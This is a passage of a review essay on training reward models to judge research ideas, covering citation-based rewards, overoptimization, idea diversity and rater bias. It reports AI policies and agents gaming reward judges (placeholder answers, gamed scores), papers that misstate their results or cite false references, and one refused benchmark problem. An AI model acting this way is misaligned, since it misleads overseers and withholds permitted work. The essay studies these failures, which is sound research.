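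Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, where most funding decisions now fall. Within this range, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half would have a better review score than one from the less-cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

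Both results can be true, because large groups of grants can show a small average difference even when predictions about individual grants are very poor. That difference benefits a funder that supports thousands of projects but hardly helps a group with money for only one.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers may recognise the best 2% of applications and the weak ones but be unable to rank those in between. Even their success at picking the best is uncertain, since well-known scientists may attract both good scores and citations. The reanalysis may also make reviewers look worse than they are, because removing the weaker grants leaves less variation for the scores to predict. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of applications, and a lottery could then choose among them.

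### Work that is recognised late

Counting citations after a few years can also give the wrong answer about which research succeeded. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, but most geologists didn't accept that they move until the 1960s. Katalin Karikó struggled to win grants for her work on messenger RNA in the 1990s. She and Drew Weissman published an important advance in 2005, vaccines using it reached the public in 2020, and the two researchers won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

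The NIH data include grants awarded as late as 2008 but count citations only up to 2013. A similar count five years after Mendel's paper would have labelled it a failure, and a reward model trained on that label would have learned to give such work low scores.

These famous cases can't show how often good work goes unrecognised, because nobody can count the good ideas that are still neglected. This is the survivorship bias that Olah warned about.

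One could train a model on old research instead. Papers from the 1980s have had forty years to attract citations, long enough for many neglected ones to be recognized. A language model would have the same problem with hindsight as Scientific Judge, but training a new one only on text from before 1990 would largely avoid it. The new model would still learn which ideas succeeded with the instruments and computers of the following decades, which may be a poor guide to what will succeed in future decades.

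### Measuring taste by results

Some research produces results within hours, so its results can replace expert opinion. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal around eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model under test only chooses and interprets the experiments. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, implements them and isn't told whether the researcher is a person or a model. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one GPU, and its final score comes from test data the researcher never sees.

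Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the expert baseline. If a model and the expert finish with different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the computing time each took to reach the lower score.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, averaged over problems. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied between problems. Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one of the eight problems. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts', so it might do better with an equal budget.

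Measuring efficiency by computing time saved can make a small difference in results look large. Suppose an expert scores 98 after 10 hours and 100 after 40 hours. A model that scores 100 after 10 hours counts as four times as efficient, although it led the expert by only two points after 10 hours. This may help explain why two of Jaffe and Sherburn's trends differ so much. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

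The experts still had some better habits. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for improvement.

To test how much the models relied on a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, a drop is unsurprising, because the models had to decide for themselves what a good result would look like, and Opus 4.5 often built tests that predicted the real score poorly.

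TasteVal also provides little information about who has original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Most combined known methods, and the rest adjusted existing ones. Combining known methods well may be the best strategy with 40 hours and one processor.

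### Training on results

Using TasteVal itself as a reward would be expensive because GRPO needs several attempts at the same problem for every update. At $282 per attempt, 64 attempts would cost about $18,000.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used shorter experiments. On one of its two problems, a model proposed ways to improve GRPO. Another model wrote the code for each idea, and the reward was the resulting accuracy on mathematics questions. Ideas that failed to run got a reward of 0.

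Over 40 rounds of training, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round didn't improve. On the other problem, which was to train a small language model faster, the policy's ideas became much less varied. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end.

The policy may mostly have learned to propose ideas that run. The unmodified method had an accuracy of 0.48. If every idea that ran had only matched that accuracy, the average reward would have been 0.253 when about 53% of ideas ran and 0.343 when about 71% ran. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning behind them ran less often, and training made the model's reasoning shorter.

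This kind of training rewards a good average, but research often depends on the best result. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, while risky ideas score 0.7 one time in five and 0 the rest of the time. The risky ideas average 0.14, so training will push the policy towards the safe one. But a lab that can try 20 risky ideas has a 99% chance that at least one will score 0.7. So even accurate results can train bad taste if the reward averages them when the best one matters most.

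Si and colleagues had more success when they left the weights unchanged and showed the models the results of earlier ideas before asking for new ones. The best method for the mathematics questions was 69.4% accurate, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other problem, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the human record is 2.1 minutes.

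A reward based on results also depends on who carries out the idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas about GRPO ran 84% of the time when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% of the time when GPT-5 wrote it. This may be less of a problem with newer models. Bansal and colleagues had two of them implement the same 66 ideas, and for 58 the results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

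### Can many attempts replace taste?

If testing ideas is cheap enough, a laboratory may not need much taste to find a good one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which a benchmark did nearly all the judging. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, as people might someday have to do with AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

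gap recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) / (best possible result − weak teacher)

Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, and shared their findings with each other. They recovered 97% for about $18,000. Anthropic concludes that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste, and that the main bottleneck would then be evaluating the results.

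This is strong evidence that agents can make rapid progress on a clear goal, but people supplied some of the taste. They picked a problem with a single reliable score and gave each agent a different starting point, such as reweighting training examples. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers did.

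The winning methods also worked less well in other settings. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic had tested only one idea at that scale, so the failure may not be typical. It also had to disqualify some results because the agents had gamed the score.

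Generating more ideas can't fully make up for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Suppose an idea's benchmark score correlates at 0.3 with its usefulness in a real system. By the earlier formula, the top-scoring idea out of 10,000 would be only about 1.2 standard deviations more useful than average. Raising the correlation to 0.6 would double that gain, while generating another 10,000 ideas would hardly change it.

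### Better designs, weaker questions

Political science has no such benchmark. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) introduce SnyderBench, which compares AI research proposals with the work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. They showed 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and asked them to propose new studies of cause and effect. PhD candidates and AI graders compared these proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and, separately, which study would teach people more about something important if nobody knew the answers yet.

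GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the comparisons. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 did better on design than Snyder's papers. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, but the two groups may differ in many other ways. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which similar people or places are treated differently because of a rule or an accident. But graders often found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

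The result for designs is impressive but has two limitations. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models may have had an advantage from methods that became common later. And nobody carried out the proposals. A proposed natural experiment may turn out to have too little data, or its groups may be less similar than they seemed. AI ideas for language-model research also looked better than human ones until people tried them.

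The result for questions is harder to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that there may be no objective quality for a model to learn, and that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with a blind comparison, unless the graders could tell which proposals came from a person.

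Low agreement between graders also doesn't rule out a real difference, because graders could share a weak preference for the kind of question Snyder asks without agreeing about individual pairs. Suppose each grader prefers Snyder's question 65% of the time, independently of the others. Two graders will then agree on 54.5% of pairs, exactly as often as expected by chance, so their kappa is 0, but Snyder's questions would still clearly win overall.

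### Which judgements can results train?

Choosing a project involves two different estimates:

expected value = chance of success × value if it succeeds

Results can train the first estimate if they arrive soon enough and someone can recognise success. Wen and colleagues' system had 6,000 results to learn from. A model can also learn from results which experiment will distinguish between two explanations, whether an improvement is larger than the noise, and when to abandon an approach. In the opening example, the risky theory has a 5% chance of success, and a record of a few hundred comparable projects could show whether that figure is too high or too low.

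The record would need to include failures. Automated research makes this easier because a laboratory can save every idea its agents try. But the record would still leave out the ideas they never tried, so the laboratory would also need to sometimes test ideas that its model predicts will fail.

Slow research produces too few results to serve as a reward, even when everyone agrees on the goal. If a research direction takes twenty years to evaluate, it produces one result in that time, and by then the field has changed. Faster measures, such as whether an early experiment works, can help only if they correlate with eventual success, and checking this takes just as long. Some AI safety research has the additional problem that it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

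The second estimate depends on what people want from research. Suppose the survey and the theory both succeed. The survey saves twenty groups a month of work each, and the theory explains something nobody understood before but has no immediate use. No experiment can show which is worth more. Some of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues recorded were about facts, which results could settle in principle. Others were about how much importance or novelty should count, so the researchers could agree about every result and still choose different projects.

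A laboratory could keep the two estimates separate by training a model on results to predict whether a project will succeed, and asking people how much its success would be worth. If the theory has a 5% chance of success and the survey is almost certain to work, the theory is the better choice only for someone who thinks its success would be worth at least twenty times as much as the survey's.

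## What goes wrong when an AI system optimizes a learned measure of taste?

Training a policy against a reward model favors whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the ideas. In published experiments the scores rise, but it is much less clear that the ideas get better.

### High win rates from model judges

Tong and colleagues used a small version of Scientific Judge, their citation-trained reward model, to train a policy called Scientific Thinker. The policy was trained to propose a follow-up to each of 4,000 highly cited papers from early 2025. Its ideas beat those of the same model before training 81.5% of the time on 200 other papers from the same months, and 83.0% of the time on 200 papers from later in the year.

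Three language models picked the winners by majority vote, and nobody carried out any of the ideas, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. When they replaced the judge with the same small model before its citation training, the policy still won 73.0% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. That is about three-quarters of the gain achieved with the citation-trained judge, although the untrained judge was far worse at predicting citations (58.1% against 77.3%). Citation training probably added something, because the gap between the two policies was wider on the later papers, at 12.5 points. But much of the improvement may come from writing in a way that language models generally rate highly.

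Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report a similar gain in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. They split each computer science paper into a research goal and an idea for reaching it, and sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year. They trained a reward model to predict a paper's level from its goal and idea, then used that model to train a policy that generates ideas. Three OpenAI models judged whether each new idea was impactful by comparing it with the original paper's idea. By majority vote, the share judged impactful rose from 30.7% before training to 51.7% after.

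Training improved the policy's ideas according to all three judges, but the share of ideas rated impactful varied widely between judges. GPT-5.1 rated 19.9% of the trained policy's ideas impactful, and GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% impactful.

One of the published examples also claims results for a method that nobody had built. The trained policy was proposing a way to stop people from fooling a face-recognition system with, for instance, a photograph. It wrote that its method achieves state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks with far fewer labelled samples than usual. Kale and colleagues nevertheless present the idea as an improvement because it is more concrete than the earlier versions. A single example can't show how common such claims are, but when a reward model learns only from published papers, its training data includes few promising ideas that failed.

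### Why further training can undo the gains

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is trained for too long against a proxy reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then trained a policy against one of the smaller models. Both rewards rose at first, but later the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising, which is called overoptimization.

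Under reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the formula

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the policy, as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. That divergence is the average, over answers the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The constant α reflects how much the policy gains from the proxy, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

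With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the true reward is 1 at d = 1, peaks at about 1.8 near d = 4.5, and falls back to zero near d = 12.2. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before training. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20, which means a typical answer from the trained policy is roughly 500 million times likelier than it was originally. That is less extreme than it sounds, because any particular paragraph is very unlikely to begin with. Under this formula, the true reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance to the peak, whatever the constants.

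Random errors in the proxy wouldn't cause this fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then on average

true gain = proxy gain × variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

If true quality and scoring error have equal variance, an idea that scores four points above average is about two points better than average, so a higher proxy score still predicts a better idea. The true reward falls only if the errors grow on the kinds of answer that training finds. Independent mistakes by raters would slow a policy's improvement, but a weakness that all the raters share, such as a liking for confident claims, could make its ideas worse.

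Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing the KL divergence, as Tong and colleagues also do in training, had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early.

### What later tests found

Those experiments used GPT-3 models in 2022, but later researchers have found the same pattern with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the same formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

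Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a maximum KL divergence of K, they show that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The reasoning resembles the earlier calculation about picking the best of 100 ideas. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of n normally distributed answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, so each additional comparison helps less. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Letting the policy move further than the data can support brings no benefit and risks overoptimization.

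Aouad and colleagues also found that the pattern held with very noisy labels, including in one set of experiments where 33.6% of the labels were wrong. Two raters who made that many independent errors would agree on about 55% of pairs or slightly more, close to the 53% that Baig and colleagues found among AI safety researchers before discussion. This is encouraging for learning from experts who disagree, provided their errors are independent. But the true reward was again a language model's score, and the researchers selected from answers that a fixed model had already written instead of training a policy.

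The most relevant recent test concerns fiction, where there is also no correct answer to check. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on Reddit votes for short stories and treated its preferences as the true reward. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it, some of which answered immediately while others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories, but the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

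With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's true rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained against the same judge without any story training had reached 542. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a smaller follow-up with another model as the standard was inconclusive. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Scientific Judge, which also reasons before answering and was trained by a similar method. Its accuracy on pairs of published papers doesn't show how well it works as a reward.

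No such curve is known for research taste. Tong and colleagues compared their policy's ideas before and after training, which gives only one point on the curve. With a win rate of 81.5%, the policy could still have been improving or could have already passed its peak.

### Getting the judge to do the work

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, watched what their policy wrote during training and found many ways it earned rewards without proposing good ideas. They gave it research questions from accepted conference papers. A judge, also a language model, compared each proposal with the real paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the methods matched and 0 if they didn't.

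Some of the proposals that earned undeserved rewards were very long, and others were too vague to be wrong. In the strangest ones, the policy wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which was given the question and the abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, compared its own idea with the abstract, and rewarded the proposal for the good match.

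Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty sets of instructions for the judge before replacing it with a committee of three models. Two analyse the proposal and respond to each other's arguments, and the third reads the discussion and decides. To test these designs, seven experts labelled 177 proposals from the training runs. By their labels, 85% of the proposals that the single judge rewarded deserved it. The figure rose to 90.6% with one analyst and 100% with the full committee.

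That is good evidence that debate helps, but weaker evidence that the final judge is safe to optimize against. The same 177 proposals guided the choice of design, so they aren't an independent test. Even if the committee had scored all 177 correctly, its true error rate could still be about 1.7%. A policy that writes tens of thousands of proposals would trigger some of those errors, and training would reinforce them. The committee also used the real abstract as an answer key, so it would give no reward to a better idea that wasn't in the paper.

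### Removing the polish

A policy that trains on a person's taste has no answer key. Gu and colleagues, who trained reward models on individual raters' scores, expected three problems: polished wording, old ideas in new packaging, and claims about experiments that nobody had run. Their system, TIGER, deals with the wording by having a separate model rewrite each proposal in neutral language before the reward model sees it. Another model grades the proposal from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and every missing point costs a quarter of a point of reward:

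reward = taste score − penalties for faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence − penalties for format and length

Suppose a flashy proposal gets a taste score of 4.6 but claims results that don't exist, so it scores 1 for faithfulness. It also scores 2 for novelty and gets full marks otherwise. The two low scores reduce its total by 1.25 points, and its length of 2,500 characters reduces it by another 0.5, leaving 2.85. A plainer proposal with a taste score of 4.0 that falls one point short on feasibility ends up with 3.75.

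Gu and colleagues then removed one component of the system at a time and trained a new policy each time. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose ratings had been used to train the reward model, compared each reduced version's ideas with the full system's.

| Component removed | Comparisons won by the full system |
|---|---|
| Five quality penalties | 69 of 76 (90.8%) |
| Taste score | 51 of 76 (67.1%) |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 (59.2%) |

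The benefit of rewriting could be due to chance. The quality penalties clearly mattered, and they seem to have mattered more than taste. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these results imply that a policy trained on the penalties without taste would beat one trained on taste without the quality penalties about 83% of the time. Terra would also judge that comparison, so the penalties apparently did more to satisfy Terra than the model of Terra's own preferences did.

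A further comparison supports this. Gu and colleagues had the untrained policy write eight ideas per request and used the reward model to pick one. The full system beat these picks in 60 of 76 comparisons, just as often as it beat single ideas from the untrained policy. Using the reward model only to choose among ideas therefore brought no visible benefit.

The human evidence is thinner. One PhD researcher preferred their own policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did so in 17 of 30. That makes 36 wins out of 60, and coin flips would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. Neither researcher judged the reduced versions, so it isn't clear that the penalties improve the ideas by human standards. The rewriter, the quality judge and the reward model all started from the same Qwen model, so they may share its blind spots.

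### Checklists

Breaking quality into small questions makes it easier to see what a policy has learned. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a judge that answers nine yes-or-no questions about each proposal, such as whether it states a testable hypothesis and whether it has a backup plan. A different model did the final scoring, which reduces the risk of rewarding the training judge's quirks.

Training improved some qualities far more than others, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. The share of first drafts that passed the writing item rose from 75% to 96%, and the share that based their ideas properly on earlier work rose from 85% to 99%. The pass rate for feasibility rose only from 9% to 19%, and the pass rate for the item about risks rose from 1% to 3%.

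Turning the checklist answers into a reward can also go wrong. The published formula has five primary items and four secondary ones. If a proposal passes at least four primary items, only the primary items count towards its reward. Otherwise, all nine count. A proposal that passes three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore scores 7, while a perfect proposal scores 5. If the training code followed this formula, it would have given some of the best proposals a lower reward than weaker ones. A flaw like this is much easier to find in a short formula than in a neural network with billions of parameters, which is another argument for checklists.

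### Papers that look better than the research behind them

Rewriting and checklists can only assess what a document contains. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three AI agents ran experiments and wrote 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 it gave typical human submissions to ICLR. Three other AI reviewers then assessed the papers with access to the code and logs, and the human team checked the results by hand.

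| Agent | Score from paper alone | Score with code and logs | Paper doesn't match code or results | False references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Both the reviewers and the evidence changed, so the files may not explain the whole drop in scores. The mismatches are harder to dispute. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Newer agents may be more careful, but these agents had not trained against any of the reviewers. A policy trained on scores based only on the paper would learn to write more like Claude Code than like Codex, although Codex reported its results far more faithfully.

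One remedy is to review the research itself. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the paper with a package of claims, code and records that software can check, so that human reviewers can concentrate on judgement. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tests claims in such packages and reports two errors in papers, which the papers' authors confirmed, but it warns that passing the tests doesn't certify a claim. The tests also can't show whether a correct result was worth having, so they protect a measure of taste from false evidence but don't improve the taste itself.

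Language models may also overrate AI work in general. Zhang and colleagues think both of their automated reviews gave the agents' papers too much credit. For example, both praised honesty about negative results, which the team thinks human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength. In Tong and colleagues' main result, both ideas in each pair came from a model, so a general preference for AI writing wouldn't affect it, but a preference for particular features of AI writing would if training made those features more common.

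### Fewer kinds of idea

Even an accurate reward can leave a laboratory with many versions of the same proposal. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best possible policy then writes each idea with a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward/λ)

Suppose a policy starts out proposing safe surveys and risky theories equally often, and the reward model scores surveys just 0.1 higher. If λ is 0.1, the optimal policy proposes 2.7 surveys for every theory. If λ is 0.01, the weight used by both Kale and colleagues and *EvoIdeator*, it proposes about 22,000. These figures show how a slight preference can nearly eliminate a kind of research, but they aren't predictions, because real training stops well short of the optimum and GRPO rescales the rewards.

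Several studies have observed this narrowing. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites an experiment on storytelling and idea generation in which Llama 2 models trained on human preferences clustered around a few themes. The entropy of their word choices, a measure of unpredictability, was three to six times lower. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites evidence that the narrowing comes mainly from reinforcing successful answers, whereas penalising failed ones spreads their lost probability over all the alternatives.

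When Si and colleagues trained a policy on experimental results, it came to propose mostly two simple changes. They tried several fixes. A bonus for longer answers stopped the policy's reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose. A bonus for diversity kept the ideas about as varied as before.

Other methods try to reward unusual outputs only when they are also good. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) groups correct solutions by strategy and gives more weight to the rare ones. *GARDO* (2025), on image generation, multiplies the reward of images that are both good and unusual instead of adding a separate bonus for being unusual. Both methods need a reliable way to tell which outputs are good. For research ideas, that would usually be the reward model itself, so a promising theory that it scores too low would get no extra reward.

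Using several different models might preserve more variety. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 87% of Codex's papers were empirical studies and 79% of Kimi Code's papers proposed new methods, even though both agents had the same topics and similar guidelines. But training both agents with the same reward model could gradually remove that difference.

### Asking people again

Most of these failures happen because the policy starts producing output unlike the reward model's training data. Mishra and colleagues saw a version of this when they used models to judge machine-written mathematics problems. The natural remedy is to keep collecting human judgements of the policy's current output and retrain the reward model on them.

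Salimi and colleagues came closest to repeated labelling. Their experts labelled proposals from the training runs, and those labels helped correct the judge. Tong, Kale, Gu and their colleagues did not update their reward models while the policy trained. So there is some evidence that fresh labels expose exploits, but none yet that repeated rounds of labelling keep a measure of research taste reliable.

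The main obstacle is the number of labels required. Suppose a trained policy's ideas really are better than the original ones in 81.5% of pairs, the rate at which language models preferred Scientific Thinker's ideas. By the earlier estimate, a safety researcher working alone picks the better of two proposals about 62% of the time. Such raters would prefer the trained policy's ideas in only about 58% of pairs, and a test would need roughly 340 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At six minutes per proposal, reading both proposals in each pair would take about 68 hours.

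Repeating the test at five stages of training would take 340 hours and could show roughly where the ideas stop getting better. That is a lot of time, but much less than carrying out the ideas would take. The 43 projects in the execution study described earlier took about 4,400 hours.

### Errors that nobody notices

In most fields, a flawed idea that gets past reviewers eventually fails in the laboratory. AI safety research can't always rely on this. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the checking that their successors are safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents aren't attempting sabotage. A dangerous system might already be in use by the time anyone discovered the mistake.

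They argue that when a task lacks clear criteria and human judgement on it is systematically flawed, training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and keeps the rest. One of their examples is deciding which research directions deserve resources, which is research taste.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and that 100 papers contain ten obvious errors and two subtle ones. The reviewers catch 9.4 errors on average and miss 2.6. If training eliminates the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, they catch 0.4 and miss 1.6. To the reviewers, errors seem to have fallen by 96%, but the number they miss has fallen by only 38%. If training also made subtle errors more common, the papers could look better while becoming less reliable.

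More papers may not help, because their errors can be related. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If half of each study's risk comes from an assumption they all share, the chance is at least 5%. A reward model that favored studies based on that assumption would make this kind of shared risk more likely.

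Debate is a less convincing remedy here than it was for Salimi and colleagues, because their judges could consult the real abstract. In safety research, debate is supposed to narrow a complicated question to a step that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that experts may disagree about that step too, and that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

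They don't estimate how common such errors would be, and they accept that human research also contains undetected errors. They also note that many of the mistakes current models make are fairly easy to catch. It is therefore an empirical question how much worse automated research would be, and they suggest an experiment that could help answer it. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. A learned measure of taste could be tested similarly. Experts would write attractive proposals, each with a known fatal flaw, and count how often the reward model ranked them above sound ones.

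## Whose taste does the reward encode?

A reward model could detect every fatal flaw in a proposal and still encode one group's idea of what matters. Ranking the sound proposals depends on priorities, and whose priorities the model encodes depends on who supplied the labels and how the developer combined them.

### Who supplies the labels?

Tong and colleagues, who trained their reward model on citations, describe a citation count as a community verdict. Only people who write papers contribute to that count, and they add to it with every paper. A laboratory that publishes fifty papers a year therefore has far more influence than a researcher who publishes one, and the doctors, engineers and teachers who use research have hardly any.

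Citations also favor fast-growing topics. Suppose every paper cites 30 of the previous year's papers on its own topic. If a topic produces 100 papers every year, each receives an average of 30 citations. If another topic produces 100 papers one year and 200 the next, each of the first 100 receives an average of 60. Two average papers from these topics would differ by enough to enter Tong and colleagues' training data, even if they were equally good. A topic's size alone raises the maximum number of citations a paper can receive, but not the average, because the citations are spread over more papers. For example, a paper can collect 1,000 citations in a year only if at least 1,000 papers that could cite it appear that year.

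Tong and colleagues acknowledge that matching papers by subcategory and period doesn't remove all such bias, partly because their categories are still coarse. Their policy also trains on follow-ups to highly cited papers. Popularity therefore influences both the topics the policy trains on and the ideas it is rewarded for.

Journal tiers reflect the preferences of editors and referees, and of whoever ranked the journals. In management, Gong and colleagues relied on their own experts and consulted others only about borderline cases. In the other seven social sciences, experts in each field nominated journals, and the team checked the nominations against citation statistics and lists that tenure committees use. The team made the final decision on every boundary between tiers. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on these tiers may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant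 schools of thought.

These models would also agree with each other more than people do. Any two of the fine-tuned management models agreed with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with less than 0.05 among the human raters. An author whose idea one editor dislikes can try another journal and may well get a different answer, but a second model trained on the same tiers is much more likely to give the same rating as the first.

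TASTE is a test rather than a reward, but Baig and colleagues expect people to use it to evaluate methods for training research judgement. Its ten raters came from the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation, and had six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Three of them supplied 79 of the 92 labels and four supplied none, partly because Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident preferences, which gives more influence to people who often feel sure. All ten raters helped check the labels, so the most confident person's choices faced some scrutiny.

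The instructions also shaped the labels. Baig and colleagues asked the raters to judge as mentors choosing projects for Anthropic's fellowship, where two people work for four months with a limited computing budget. An idea deserved the top score if it would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. The human proposals behind the benchmark came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and all concerned empirical work. This is reasonable for choosing fellowship projects, but a rater who thought the field mainly needed ten years of theory had little chance to express that view.

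Labels from language models reflect how their developers trained them. Fan and colleagues took their starting weights from the choices of three companies' models. Training could have shaped those choices without any company intending to train preferences about quantum algorithms. Many frontier models failed to use the lowest tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to training that rewards agreeable answers. Such training could produce a lenient judge of research even if the developer only wanted a polite assistant.

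### How do gatekeepers treat unusual work?

The people behind these labels may share biases that more labels won't remove. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested this during a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored a random 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10. They didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

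A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower. Evaluators also scored proposals close to their own expertise up to 1.1 points lower, and novelty had an effect of similar size. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more problems in familiar work, and that everyone tends to misunderstand work that departs from what they know.

Averaging scores makes a shared bias like this more likely to determine which proposal ranks higher. Suppose two proposals are equally good, but evaluators mark the more novel one down by an average of one point. In this study, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after accounting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. If this remaining variation is random and normally distributed, a single evaluator will score the conventional proposal higher about 66% of the time, and the average of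 15 evaluators' scores will be higher for it about 95% of the time.

Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may actually have worse prospects on average. But evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about conventional ones, so if novel research has more extreme outcomes, their scores didn't reflect it. A reward model trained on such scores would have trouble identifying a theory with a small chance of a very large success.

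Citations could correct the evaluators' caution if novel work eventually gets noticed. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed the citations of 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001. They measured novelty by how far a paper combined earlier knowledge in new ways. They found that novel papers tended to gain recognition late and were less likely to be among the most cited over a short period. Novel papers also usually appeared in journals with a lower-than-expected impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. A reward that combined early citations with journal rankings would therefore still undervalue novel work.

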